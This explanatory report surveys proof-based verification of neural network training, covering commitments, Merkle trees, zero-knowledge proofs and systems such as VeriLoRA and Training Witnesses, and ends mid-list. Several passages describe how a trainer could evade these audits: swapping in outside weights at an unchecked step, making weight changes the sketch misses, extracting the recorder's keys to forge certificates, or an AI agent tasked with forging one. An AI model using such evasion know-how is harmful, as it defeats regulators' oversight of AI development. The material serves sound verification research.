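# Requirements for deploying proof-based verification of neural network training

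## What does it mean to prove how a neural network was trained?

Proof-based verification of training is meant to let a company that trains an AI model convince an outsider of particular facts about the training, such as which data it used or how much computation it took, without handing over the data or the model. Cryptographers call the two parties the prover and the verifier. For AI training, plainer names are the trainer, who makes claims about the training run, and the auditor, who checks them.

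Nobody can yet prove how the largest models were trained, though prototypes exist for small training jobs and for single steps of larger ones. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026) observe in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that rules for the largest models increasingly depend on how much computation went into them, while enforcement still relies on trainers' own reports.

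### A training step and its traces

A neural network is a long list of numbers, its weights, together with a fixed recipe for combining them with an input to get an output. Training adjusts the weights, one training step at a time. Each step uses a small portion of the data, called a batch. In the forward pass the chips run the batch through the network and compute the loss, a number that measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones. The backward pass then works out the gradient: for every weight, how the loss would change if that weight grew slightly. Finally the optimiser, which is just the rule for updating, moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, write the simplest version as

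θᵢ₊₁ = θᵢ − η ∇L(Bᵢ; θᵢ)

where θᵢ stands for the weights before step i, Bᵢ for the batch, ∇L for the gradient of the loss, and η for the learning rate, which sets the size of the move. Most optimisers in real use also carry running averages of past gradients from one step to the next. These averages are the optimiser state.

A model with a single weight θ illustrates the formula. Suppose θ should match the numbers in the batch, and the loss is half the average squared difference between θ and those numbers. The gradient is then θ minus the average of the batch. If θ starts at 0, η is 0.5 and the batch is {1, 3}, the gradient is −2 and the new weight is 1. The batch {2, 2} has the same average, so it gives the same gradient and the same new weight, and someone who sees only the new weight cannot tell which batch produced it.

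A large run repeats such steps thousands or millions of times over weeks or months, on hundreds or thousands of chips (Shavit, 2023, *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*). It leaves behind the data and the order in which the chips consumed it, the code and its settings, logs of the loss, and the random seed, a number from which the software derives every "random" choice, such as the starting weights. It also leaves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at one point in training, often with the optimiser state. Checkpoints are large; one copy of the weights of Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion weights, takes about 810 gigabytes. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) calls the data, code and intermediate checkpoints together the training transcript.

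A finished model doesn't include its training transcript, and many different transcripts can end in the same weights. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud note that a trainer could even present a transcript that starts from the final weights and takes no training steps. Coincidences like the one between {1, 3} and {2, 2} are harder to arrange in a real network. Suliman and colleagues found that known methods of swapping in other data leave errors well above ordinary rounding noise, so an auditor can detect them. They also conjecture that finding an exact substitute among valid training examples may be computationally infeasible. Both points help only an auditor who has the checkpoints to compare.

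According to *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021), a valid training log is necessary and sufficient to show that a model *can* come from a given dataset. Showing that the model did come from that dataset also requires something that ties the log to the actual training run, and that tie must exist before the trainer has a reason to falsify the record.

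The amount of computation used in training is just as hard to determine from outside. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had taken fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, and that outsiders had generally guessed too high. This correction was also a company's statement about its own training runs. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported it in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), adding that laboratories usually keep such figures secret for competitive reasons.

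### Commitments and Merkle roots

The usual way to fix a record in advance is with a commitment, a short fingerprint of the data that keeps its owner from changing it later unnoticed. Most commitments use a cryptographic hash function, which turns a file of any length into a string of, say, 256 bits. The same file always gives the same string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different files that give the same one. A trainer who publishes a file's hash can later open the commitment by showing the file, and anyone can then recompute the hash and compare. If outsiders might guess the file's contents, the trainer adds a secret random number before hashing, so that they can't check their guesses against the published hash.

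With a single hash over a whole dataset, the trainer would have to show all of it to prove anything about one document. A Merkle tree removes that problem by hashing in pairs. Take four documents A, B, C and D, and write H for the hash function:

```
                 R = H(hAB, hCD)
                /               \
     hAB = H(hA, hB)        hCD = H(hC, hD)
       /        \             /        \
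  hA = H(A)  hB = H(B)   hC = H(C)  hD = H(D)
```

The trainer publishes only R, the Merkle root. Months later, the auditor asks for the third document, C. The trainer sends C and two fingerprints, hD and hAB, so the auditor never sees A, B or D. The auditor hashes C to get hC, hashes hC with hD to get hCD, then hashes hAB with hCD and checks that the result equals R. If the trainer had changed even one letter of C, the result would not match R unless the trainer had found two inputs with the same hash.

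Checking one document in a collection of four takes two accompanying fingerprints, and each doubling of the collection adds one more, so thirty are enough for a billion items. The items can also be other data, such as a model's weights. In the design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, the trainer publishes one fingerprint before the first training step. It covers the Merkle root of the dataset, the Merkle root of the starting weights, and a hash of the training specification, which is a machine-readable description of everything done in a training step.

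The commitment fixes what the trainer promised, but it does not show that document C was ever included in a training batch. Without a further proof, it is "a signed declaration of intent with no tie to physical work", as Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues put it.

### What a zero-knowledge proof guarantees

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about hidden data is true and reveals nothing else about the data. For a training step, the statement might be that three commitments are to some old weights, a batch and some new weights, and that one step on the batch turns the old weights into the new ones. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) extends this to a whole training run. The trainer proves that a committed model results from correct training on a committed dataset, and the auditor learns nothing more about either.

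Such a proof needs three properties. Completeness means that the auditor accepts an honest trainer's proof. A test that fails honest runs could be used to make false accusations. Soundness means that the auditor accepts a false claim only with a small, stated probability. If one round of random questions exposes a lie half the time, a lie will survive twenty rounds with fresh questions less than once in a million. Zero knowledge means that the proof reveals nothing except that the claim is true. Formally, a program with no access to the secrets must be able to produce something that looks just like the real proof. The claim itself is public, so a trainer who proves that a run took fewer than 10²⁵ operations discloses that bound.

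Proofs of training practically need a fourth property, succinctness. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a proposal for auditing language models, lists this property, which means that the proof's size and the time needed to check it grow more slowly than the computation being proved. Without it, the auditor might as well redo the computation. People often use "zero-knowledge" loosely to mean only "succinct". Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) warn in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* that people in the cryptocurrency business apply the term to proofs that are short but hide nothing.

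To prove a computation, the trainer first rewrites it as constraints, elementary equations between numbers. Proving cost is roughly proportional to how many there are. The numbers live in a finite field, which for present purposes means the whole numbers from 0 to p − 1 for some prime p, with every result reduced to its remainder after division by p. Take p = 97 and a tiny piece of a network that multiplies two inputs, 4 and 2, by two weights, 3 and 5, and adds the products. Three constraints describe it:

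- w₁ · x₁ − m₁ = 0
- w₂ · x₂ − m₂ = 0
- m₁ + m₂ − y = 0

The correct values are m₁ = 12, m₂ = 10 and y = 22. Together with the weights and inputs, they form what cryptographers call the witness, which stays secret.

Checking a billion equations one by one would be slow and would expose the witness, so the auditor checks a random combination of them. Call the left-hand sides e₁, e₂ and e₃ and form the expression e₁ + e₂r + e₃r². If all three equations hold, it is zero for every r. Suppose the trainer falsely claims y = 23. Then e₃ is −1 and the expression becomes −r², which is zero for only one of the 97 possible values of r, r = 0. In general, if any of n equations is false, the expression is zero for at most n − 1 values of r. With a million equations and a field whose elements are 256 bits long, a common size, the chance of missing a false equation is below one in 10⁷⁰. The trainer must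 commit to the witness before anyone draws r, and further cryptography lets the auditor confirm that the expression is zero without seeing the values. Real systems do this in very different ways, but Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, find that most use the same few ingredients: commitments, random checks on long sums, and tables of permitted input-output pairs for functions that are awkward to write as equations.

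Writing constraints by hand for every program is laborious. Developers can avoid much of this work by using a zkVM, a general-purpose virtual machine that produces a zero-knowledge proof that a program ran correctly.

### Why the order of addition matters

Arithmetic in a finite field is exact, but AI chips round their results, so the order in which they add numbers can change the sum. Many training runs store numbers in a 16-bit format called BF16, which keeps eight binary digits of precision, so between 256 and 512 it can represent only even numbers. Adding 256, 1 and 1 from left to right in BF16 first gives 257, which is halfway between 256 and 258, and the standard rule rounds it down to 256. Adding the last 1 gives 256 again. Adding the two ones first gives 2, and 256 + 2 = 258.

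(256 + 1) + 1 = 256, but 256 + (1 + 1) = 258

Chips often keep running totals in a 32-bit format, where 16,777,216 plus 1 rounds back to 16,777,216. A single output of a network may be the sum of thousands of products, and a graphics processor splits the work among many small units whose results can arrive in a different order each time. The software may also pick a different routine after a quick speed test, which Suliman and colleagues name as a source of deviations. Two honest runs from the same seed and data can therefore diverge.

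This causes trouble for every method that compares numbers. An auditor who repeats a step has to either tolerate small differences, which a cheater could exploit, or insist on a bit-exact result, meaning one identical in every bit. Most proof systems first convert the network to whole-number or fixed-point arithmetic, so they prove a slightly different computation from the one the chips performed. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues want to encode the chips' rounding rules as constraints instead, which would take an estimated ninety constraints for each multiplication and addition.

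### Three ways to check a run

An auditor can check a training step by running it again and comparing the results (replay), by asking for a zero-knowledge proof, or by relying on trusted hardware, which are chips that sign a statement about what they ran.

| | Replay | Zero-knowledge proof | Trusted hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom must the auditor trust? | Only the operators of the machines that do the replay | The cryptography and a public checking program | The chip's designer and maker, and whoever guards its keys |
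| What does the trainer disclose? | Data, code and weights for the steps under test | The claim and the commitments | Signed fingerprints of code and weights |
| Who pays? | The auditor, in chip time; the trainer, in storage | The trainer, in chip time for the proofs | The buyer of the chips |

Replay is the oldest of these for neural networks. In *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), the trainer keeps checkpoints as evidence of having done the work, and the auditor retrains between a few of them. Repeating all the training would be too expensive to do routinely. Choi and colleagues estimate that a government doing so would spend as much on computing as all AI developers combined. Auditors therefore need spot checks, which verify a random sample of steps, layers or numbers. The guarantee is then statistical, and researchers have published attacks on several schemes.

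Under replay, the trainer also has to trust the auditor, which the table does not show. Choi and colleagues assume that the auditor may see the data and weights and will keep them safe. A company might accept its own government as the auditor, but would be less likely to accept a rival state. One remedy is to run the replay in a facility that is cut off from every network and releases only the verdict. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes this as its tentative plan A and zero-knowledge proofs as plan B, "if and when they mature".

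The appeal of zero-knowledge proofs is that they remove the need for that trust. Xia and colleagues report that the auditor can check a proof in milliseconds to seconds, while the trainer takes far longer to generate it than to run the training step itself. The work of proving is separate from training overhead, the extra time or cost that verification adds to the training run. A trainer can generate proofs afterwards on other machines, but anything that slows the run ties up the whole cluster. A proof also covers only the numbers the trainer committed to, so a trainer could in principle prove a compliant run while the cluster was busy with another. Better mathematics will not close this gap, so Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues add a network anchor, a device outside the trainer's control that records fingerprints of the traffic between the cluster's machines.

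Trusted hardware is the fastest of the three. The chip runs the program in a sealed-off area, called a trusted execution environment, and signs a hash of the code and weights it loaded. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that in one to four years this could be used to check that the model in service is the one that came out of training, but leaves open whether existing AI chips can be made secure enough. The main weakness is physical tampering, since the trainer usually has the chips in its own building. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report by the research organisation FAR.AI on a meeting of verification researchers, says current versions give limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks and typically do not suit large-scale training. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues add the political objection that a handful of vendors own the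 designs, and they expect purpose-built verification chips to take six to ten years. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by contrast, says the approach may be highly applicable to agreements between states. Having to trust a chip vendor is probably acceptable to a company that only wants to reassure its customers, but it could be the main point of dispute between governments that suspect each other's suppliers.

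### Who would use such proofs

The most immediate use of such a proof is checking whether a model exceeds a compute threshold, a legal limit above which extra duties apply. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) lists as one advantage of these limits that outsiders could verify computing use without learning proprietary details. A trainer may also want to show that a run left out copyrighted books or patient records, or that it included safety training. In science, a proof or a replayable record would let readers confirm that a published model came from the stated procedure. A fine-tuning service, which adapts an existing model to a client's data, could skip part of the data or use different settings, and the client would see only the result. *Optimistic verifiable training by controlling hardware nondeterminism* proposes that such a client bring in a third-party auditor. The most demanding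 use is verifying an agreement between states to limit AI development. Shavit compares this to the START treaties, under which Russia let American inspectors examine its missiles at random in exchange for certainty that the United States was keeping to the same limits. Harack and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, argue that investing in verification now can widen what is politically possible later. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues go further, saying that the tools must exist before negotiations begin, and cite as a warning the Biological Weapons Convention, which has been in force since 1975 without a verification regime.

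## What have working systems proved so far, and at what cost?

Researchers have proved training steps in zero knowledge for networks of about ten million weights, and single fine-tuning steps for language models of up to 13 billion weights. The proofs take from under a second to more than twenty minutes per step, and they cover a whole-number or fixed-point version of the step. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) tests a method that needs much less computation, on models of up to 2 billion weights. The method works with the numbers the chips actually produce, but it replays only one step in a hundred and depends on a program that the trainer must be unable to forge.

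### Proving a single step

Allen and colleagues trace the idea of a zero-knowledge proof of training to Sanjam Garg and colleagues, who also made early measurements of which parts of training take the most computation to prove. Training is harder to prove than a model's answer to one question because it runs for a long time, often uses randomness, and builds each step on the results of the last.

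The first system to prove steps of a network with millions of weights came from Sun, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *zkDL*. One obstacle was ReLU, a function between a network's layers that leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Constraints can only add and multiply, and a finite field has no negative numbers in the ordinary sense. So for each input z the trainer supplies two extra numbers, the absolute value a and a sign s, which is 1 for a positive input and 0 for a negative one. Three equations then describe the function in both the forward and the backward pass:

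- z = a · (2s − 1)
- output = a · s
- gradient passed back = gradient received · s

If z is −3, then a is 3 and s is 0. The first equation gives 3 × (−1) = −3, the output is 0, and no gradient flows back. The proof also has to show that s is 0 or 1 and that a isn't negative, or the trainer could pick values that satisfy the equations but give the wrong output.

Once the trainer has committed to the extra numbers for every layer, it can also prove the equations for one layer without first proving those for the layer before. It can therefore stack the same operation from many layers and training steps and prove them all at once. Stacking N matrix multiplications lengthens the proof only by an amount that grows with the logarithm of N. On an eight-layer image classifier with 10 million weights and batches of 64 images, Sun and colleagues needed less than a second of proving time per training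 step on a graphics processor.

Stacking alone won't cover a long run, since the trainer needs the values from every stacked step at hand when making the proof.

### Folding many proofs into one

The trainer can cover a run of any length by proving each step separately and then folding the proofs together. Suppose a run has four steps, and let C₀ to C₄ be the commitments to the weights before the first step and after each step. The trainer first proves that C₀ leads to C₁, that C₁ leads to C₂, and so on. An auditor would normally check each of these proofs with a short public program. To fold the first two proofs, the trainer writes that program as constraints and proves that there is a valid proof that C₀ leads to C₁ and another that C₁ leads to C₂. This new proof replaces the two old ones.

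```
C0 → C1    C1 → C2    C2 → C3    C3 → C4     four step proofs
      C0 → C2               C2 → C4          two merged proofs
                 C0 → C4                     one proof for the run
```

The commitments where two proofs join must match, or the trainer could splice together steps from different runs. Each level of the tree halves the number of proofs, so a run of 100,000 steps needs 17 levels. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) describes a tree of this kind, with a certificate for each epoch (one pass through the data) and a final one for the run.

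The alternative is to chain the proofs together, which cryptographers call incrementally verifiable computation. Each new proof covers the latest step and the validity of the proof before it, so the trainer always holds one proof of everything so far. Kaizen, the system in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*, works this way, and the trainer doesn't have to fix the number of steps in advance. It was tested on a 10-million-weight version of VGG-11, an image-recognition network, with batches of 16. The February 2024 preprint reports 22 minutes of proving time per step, 43 times faster than general-purpose folding. However long the run is, the final proof is 1.36 megabytes and the auditor can check it in about a tenth of a second.

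Kaizen takes 22 minutes and zkDL takes one second for networks with the same number of weights, but the number of weights is a poor measure of work. Kaizen's network, VGG-11, applies the same weights at many positions in an image, so it does far more arithmetic per weight. Kaizen's time also includes the folding.

*SUMMER* (Li and Fan, 2025) extended folding to recurrent networks, which read text one character at a time and reuse the same weights at every position. Computing a gradient requires tracing each weight's effect back through all the earlier positions, and the proof must cover this tracing. For a network of 12 million weights, proving took 70.1 seconds per step, 8.5 times faster than a version built on general-purpose incrementally verifiable computation, and used less than a tenth of the memory. The final proof is 165 kilobytes and takes 20 milliseconds to check.

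Folding saves the auditor's time, not the trainer's. Someone still has to prove every step, and for a run of 100,000 steps at SUMMER's speed that comes to

70.1 seconds × 100,000 = 7,010,000 seconds ≈ 81 days

for a model more than thirty thousand times smaller than Llama 3.1 405B. The same number of steps at Kaizen's speed would take over four years. Once the weights between steps exist, different machines can prove different steps at the same time, so 81 machines might finish SUMMER's job in about a day. The bill for machine time would stay the same.

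### Fine-tuning large models, one step at a time

The systems that handle models with billions of weights do so by proving a much smaller change. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a fine-tuning method, the original weights stay frozen and the trainer adjusts only a small correction added to them. For a weight matrix W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, the correction is a product B · A, where B has, say, 8 columns and A has 8 rows. W holds 16.8 million numbers, while B and A together hold 65,536. The trainer still has to run the batch through the whole model, but has far fewer gradients and updates to prove.

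*zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), later renamed VeriLoRA, proved single LoRA steps on six language models. With a batch of one example on one 80-gigabyte Nvidia A100 GPU, proving a step took from 122 seconds for a model with 3 billion weights to 249 seconds for one with 13 billion. Committing to the intermediate values took another 156 to 554 seconds, bringing the total for the largest model to over 13 minutes. The commitments for one step occupy between 136 and 233 megabytes. The protocol does not fold the step proofs together, so a thousand steps would leave the auditor with well over a hundred gigabytes to check.

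By the developers' figures, proving takes about a thousand times as long as the step itself. When Xia and colleagues measured the system again on a model with 7 billion weights, the ratio was 5,000 for an input of 64 tokens (the word fragments that language models read) and 11,100 for 2,048 tokens. The two groups share an author, so this was not a fully independent test. The higher ratio also looks doubtful, because proving took 253 seconds, which implies that the ordinary step took only 23 milliseconds. By the same paper's estimate, one forward pass of such a model over 2,048 tokens needs on the order of 10¹³ multiplications and additions, which would take an A100 more than 60 milliseconds at its top speed. The ordinary step used for comparison probably covered less than the whole model, and the original figure of about a thousand may be more accurate. Xia and colleagues also measured more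 work for the auditor, at 12 to 40 seconds per proof on the 7-billion model, where Liao and colleagues had reported about two.

Akgül and colleagues report a much faster system, which takes 16.8 to 31.2 seconds per LoRA step for sequences of 2,048 tokens. At that rate, proving one pass over their 200,000 training examples in batches of 64 would take 15 to 27 hours, which a company could accept. Their proof also covers the data. The trainer commits to a dataset in which every example is tagged with its source, licence and topic, and the certificate for each epoch shows that the batches met quotas, such as a cap on medical texts, without revealing which examples the trainer drew.

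These results are hard to judge for two reasons. Xia and colleagues list the size of the underlying model as not reported, and the speed means little without it. Akgül and colleagues' formula for the number of constraints counts the trainable weights and the attention mechanism but has no term for multiplying by the frozen weights, which accounts for most of the computation in a forward pass. They also use fixed-point numbers and approximate some functions with tables, so an updated weight passes the proof if it is within a set tolerance of the exact result. This raised the fine-tuned models' perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 2 to 3 percent.

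*VeriDP* (Abdolmaleki, Asadi and colleagues, 2026) proves a different kind of training step, one used to provide differential privacy, which is a guarantee that the model would have come out almost the same without any one person's data. In each step, the trainer shortens every example's gradient to at most a fixed length and then adds random noise. With a maximum of 1, the gradient (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8). A dishonest trainer could leave out the noise, or try random seeds until the noise happened to be harmless, and nobody could tell from the finished model. VeriDP therefore chooses the seed through a procedure that the trainer can't bias. It then proves for every step that the examples belong to the committed dataset, that the trainer computed and shortened their gradients correctly, and that the noise came from the seed.

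VeriDP folds these proofs into a chain. The final proof is 3 to 4 kilobytes, and the auditor can check it in 5 milliseconds or less. The trainer's proving time grows with the number of examples. Xia and colleagues report 0.34 to 8.5 seconds per example on one processor core, for networks of up to 11.2 million weights. At 8.5 seconds per example, a batch of 64 would take about nine minutes.

*zkLLMPoT* also handles models of up to 13 billion weights, but it proves a finished model's score, not the training steps that produced the model.

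### Training Witnesses

Liu and Sharma started from the problem that academic reviewers can't rerun expensive training to check a paper's claims, so they have to trust its authors. They propose a recording program that runs next to the training program on the trainer's own machines and produces a certificate that anyone can check with little computation.

For every training step, the program writes a record containing a short sketch of the weights before the step, a hash of the optimiser state, hashes of the batch, and a sketch and a hash of the weights and optimiser state afterwards. Each record also includes a signature and a hash of the previous record, so nobody can remove or reorder records unnoticed. The program uses each signing key once and hashes it to derive the next, so someone who stole a key could not use it to sign new versions of earlier records.

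The sketch has to be fast enough to compute at every step and tolerate small rounding differences when an auditor recomputes it from the released model on other hardware. The program therefore computes a few weighted sums with fixed coefficients for each row of a weight matrix. For example, if a row has the weights 3, 6 and 3 and the coefficients are 1/3, 2/3 and 2/3, the sum is 1 + 4 + 2 = 7. Changing any one weight changes the sum, but a cheat who raises the second weight by 1 and lowers the third by 1 still gets 7. If the sketch uses ℓ sums per row, any undetected change to a row must alter at least ℓ + 1 of its weights.

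Random replay is meant to catch what checking the records alone would miss. After recording the state that follows a step, the program hashes the latest records together with a one-time random number for the run and converts the hash to a number between 0 and 1. If that number is below 0.01, the program reruns the declared training step from the saved inputs and compares the sketch of the resulting weights, the complete optimiser state and one randomly chosen weight. The trainer must commit to a step's outcome before learning whether it will be replayed. Because the hash also depends on a secret inside the recording program, the trainer can't try variants of a step until one avoids replay.

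How much protection this gives depends on how the trainer cheats. If the cheating shows up in the sketch or the optimiser state, each dishonest step has a 1 percent chance of discovery. A trainer who cheats in 100 steps escapes detection with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37 percent, and one who cheats in 500 steps escapes less than 1 percent of the time. Liu and Sharma tested attacks that replaced, added or removed training sequences, and detected nearly every one large enough to influence a model. Their method outperformed the earlier statistical test by Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, which can't reliably detect added data. But they spread the attacks evenly over the run. A trainer could train a different model elsewhere and swap in its weights during a single step, which would succeed 99 times out of 100 at a replay rate of 1 percent.

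Changes that the sketch can't detect are even harder to catch. Suppose the sketch uses 20 sums per row, and the trainer alters 21 weights in one row of a model with 100 million weights without changing any of the sums. The program has a 1/100 chance of replaying that step and, if it does, a 21/100,000,000 chance of checking one of the altered weights, so the chance of discovery is about two in a billion. The paper's soundness theorem accounts for this, which makes its worst-case bound weak. Confidence that such an attack would fail rests on experimental evidence that changes the sketch can't detect are useless. Liu and Sharma searched for changes to a model with 100 million weights that would alter its behaviour on chosen texts without affecting the sketch or the model's ordinary behaviour. The sketch detected all the attempts they report. This is encouraging, but an attacker with more time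 or a better search might do better.

### What an auditor can ask about the data

An auditor can use a certificate to check whether the run used a certain text. The program slides a window of fixed length over each training sequence and records a fingerprint for every position. To check whether a test question leaked into the training data, the auditor computes the question's fingerprints in the same way and looks for them in the records. Finding them shows that the data contained the question. Not finding them is evidence that it didn't, but only because the replays make it risky to train on data that the records leave out.

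Such queries find only exact copies. A paraphrase or a translation has different fingerprints, so a developer who had trained on reworded test questions would pass. A developer could also hide data outside the batches. A training program with a dataset built into its code would need no other data, so the recording program measures the size of the compiled training step. The starting weights could also contain hidden information, and the method assumes that the auditor, who has a copy of them, would notice it.

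### The price of a fast recorder

The training overhead is low. On a model with 2.02 billion weights, split across two Nvidia H100 processors, each step took at most 19% longer and used at most 11% more memory. At the maximum slowdown, a 90-day run would take 107 days. Most of the extra time goes into copying the optimiser state and writing the records. In a short test on a smaller model, the training loss was bit-for-bit identical with and without the recorder.

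These figures hold only for the fast version, in which the recording program is obfuscated, with its secret keys hidden in scrambled code. Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer, who has the code and controls the machine, can't extract the program, modify it or forge its behaviour. Their security proof uses a different version, in which the program runs under a cryptographic guarantee such as a zkVM provides. They give no timings for the zkVM version.

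Nearly everything else depends on this assumption. The obfuscated program draws the random numbers, performs the replays, signs the results and certifies that the weights leaving one step are the ones that enter the next. A trainer who extracted the keys could forge a flawless certificate for a run that never took place, and the probabilities calculated above would no longer hold. There is little evidence so far that extracting the keys is difficult. Liu and Sharma gave the software to an AI agent running on Kimi K3, a Chinese language model, and told it to produce a false certificate, which it had not managed to do after eight hours. They say this was not a professional security audit, and they describe the part of the protection that stops the trainer's code from tampering with shared software as "best-effort".

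That may be good enough for a leaderboard of academic models, since few researchers would spend months breaking the recorder to gain a few places. A regulator checking a company with billions at stake should assume that someone will try, and a government checking a rival state can hardly rely on the recorder being intact. Trusted hardware could take over the recorder's role, with somewhat more overhead. Xia and colleagues describe a fine-tuning system that records intermediate values and later repeats randomly chosen parts of the computation inside protected chips. It slows training by 11 to 36 percent and, for a model of 14 billion weights, stores 179 to 304 gigabytes per 2,048 examples.

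### The systems side by side

| System | What it covers | Weights and batch | Arithmetic | Cost per step | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkDL | All operations of a step, with steps stacked | 10 million; 64 images | Whole numbers in a finite field | Under 1 s | Nvidia graphics processor |
| Kaizen | All steps, folded | 10 million; 16 images | Finite field | 22 min | – |
| SUMMER | All steps, folded | 12 million | Quantised numbers in a finite field | 70.1 s | – |
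| VeriLoRA | One LoRA step | 3 to 13 billion; 1 example | Scaled whole numbers in a finite field | 122–249 s, plus 156–554 s for commitments | One A100 (80 GB) |
| Verifiable Fine-Tuning | LoRA steps and data quotas, folded | Model size not reported; 2,048-token sequences | Fixed point, with a tolerance | 16.8–31.2 s | Two to four 80 GB graphics processors |
| VeriDP | Gradients, shortening and noise, folded | Up to 11.2 million | Finite field | 0.34–8.5 s per example | One processor core |
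| Training Witnesses | A signed record of every step, with 1% replayed | 100 million to 2 billion | The chips' own floating point | At most 1.19 times the usual time and 1.11 times the memory | Two H100s for the largest model |

A dash marks hardware that the paper's abstract leaves out. The cost column isn't a fair basis for ranking the systems because, as Xia and colleagues warn about a similar table, the developers measured their own systems on different hardware, with different input lengths, number formats and levels of security. Batch size matters just as much. VeriLoRA takes a few minutes to produce a proof for a single example, while one step of a large pre-training run (the long first phase in which a model learns from general text) can process millions of tokens. The last row doesn't show a proving time, because Training Witnesses produces no zero-knowledge proof of the training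 steps.

No system has yet proved a complete large pre-training run in the arithmetic that the chips used. SUMMER and Kaizen can cover a whole run, but only for small networks and in finite-field arithmetic. VeriLoRA reaches 13 billion weights by leaving nearly all of them frozen. Training Witnesses records pre-training in the chips' own arithmetic, but it checks only a sample, relies on a trusted recorder and has reached only 2 billion weights. Liu and Sharma measured the overhead at that size over 100 million tokens, while developers usually train such a model on tens of billions or more. The design by Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang is meant to cover a complete large pre-training run in the chips' own arithmetic, but it has not been built yet.

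## What should a proof of training establish?

The systems built so far prove different kinds of statement. VeriLoRA shows that a fine-tuning step followed a fixed procedure, *zkLLMPoT* shows that a finished model reaches a certain score, and the quota certificates of Akgül and colleagues show that the training batches kept to limits on their content. A model could satisfy any one of these statements and fail the other two, so it helps to give them separate names:

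- An **execution claim** is that the trainer carried out the declared procedure on the declared data.
- A **result claim** is that the finished model reaches a stated result, such as a certain loss on certain texts.
- A **rule claim** is that the run kept to a limit on computation, data or method, such as 10²⁵ operations or no patient records.

*Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training*, by Garg, Goel and colleagues, formulated the original notion of a proof of training as an execution claim, in which a model's owner shows that training followed the correct specification while keeping the data and the model private. Xia and colleagues group result claims and rule claims together because proofs of both certify a property without covering every arithmetic operation. But the difference is large for a regulator, because a rule claim is about the training run, while a result claim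 would be just as true of a model the trainer had stolen.

### Proving that a procedure was followed

The June 2026 design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues is the most detailed plan for proving execution. It begins with the fingerprint that fixes the dataset, the initial weights and the training specification. The specification lists each layer's multiplications and activation functions, the matching operations of the backward pass, and the optimiser's update. It also fixes the number format, the order in which the chips add numbers, the messages between machines, and the random seed. The checking program rejects any operation that the specification doesn't list.

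The auditor sees only a hash of the specification, which is unusual. According to *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025), proofs of training do not hide the training procedure, often a trade secret, because the public proving or checking program contains it. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang want a single public program that works for any model and reads the specification as a secret input. An outsider could then infer little more than the number of layers and the approximate scale. But a proof that a trainer followed a secret procedure is not very useful unless the trainer also proves something about that procedure, such as an upper limit on its computation.

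Before the run, the auditor picks random positions in the committed dataset. The trainer puts the examples at those positions into a batch and performs one full training step from the initial weights. The trainer then proves that the examples are at those positions in the dataset, that the step followed the specification, and that the new weights are the first entry in the public record of the run. The auditor picks the positions only after the trainer has published the fingerprint, so the trainer can't prepare the step in advance. The trainer could still behave honestly for this step and switch to other software afterwards, so the checks continue.

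During the run, the chips compute Merkle roots for six intermediate results per layer at every step. These are the layer's input and output, the output of its attention mechanism (the part that relates the words of a text to one another), and the three sets of numbers on which attention operates. The trainer publishes a chain of fingerprints like the one in *Training Witnesses*, except that each link also covers the network traffic:

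linkₜ = H(linkₜ₋₁, record of step t, fingerprint of the network traffic in step t, t)

Before training starts, the auditor must also choose a secret random seed, publish a commitment to it, and open the commitment only after signing the last link of the chain. The seed determines which steps, layers and numbers the trainer must prove. If the trainer knew the selection beforehand, they could confine any cheating to steps that nobody would check. The commitment stops the auditor from changing the selection after seeing the record.

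To answer a challenge, the trainer needs the weights from the challenged step. For a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, the weights from a hundred steps fill 81 terabytes, so the trainer might keep only the most recent ones. In that case the auditor would divide the run into windows, each with its own seed, and the trainer would have to deliver each window's proofs before deleting that window's data. If the trainer can't produce a selected number, the auditor rejects the run and does not draw a replacement.

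The trainer then repeats the selected step on ordinary chips and passes the intermediate numbers to the checking program, which runs in a zkVM. Without repeating the step, the program checks that the numbers match the published roots and that the selected numbers follow correctly from their inputs.

### One number checked from end to end

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues illustrate the checks with a two-layer neural network, with each layer on its own machine. Machine 1 multiplies the input by its weights and applies ReLU. Machine 2 does the same with machine 1's output. In each training step, machine 1 sends its output forward and machine 2 sends a gradient back. The network anchor records a fingerprint of both messages.

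To make this concrete, suppose the auditor's seed selects an output of machine 1 with the inputs (2, 3) and the weights (1.5, −0.5). The correct value is

2 × 1.5 + 3 × (−0.5) = 1.5

The program first confirms that the secret specification matches its published hash. Then it makes five checks:

1. The inputs (2, 3) belong to the Merkle root of the layer's inputs.
2. The weights (1.5, −0.5) belong to the root of the weights at the start of the step.
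3. The sum, with the chips' own rounding and order of addition, is 1.5, and the root of the layer's outputs has 1.5 at the selected position.
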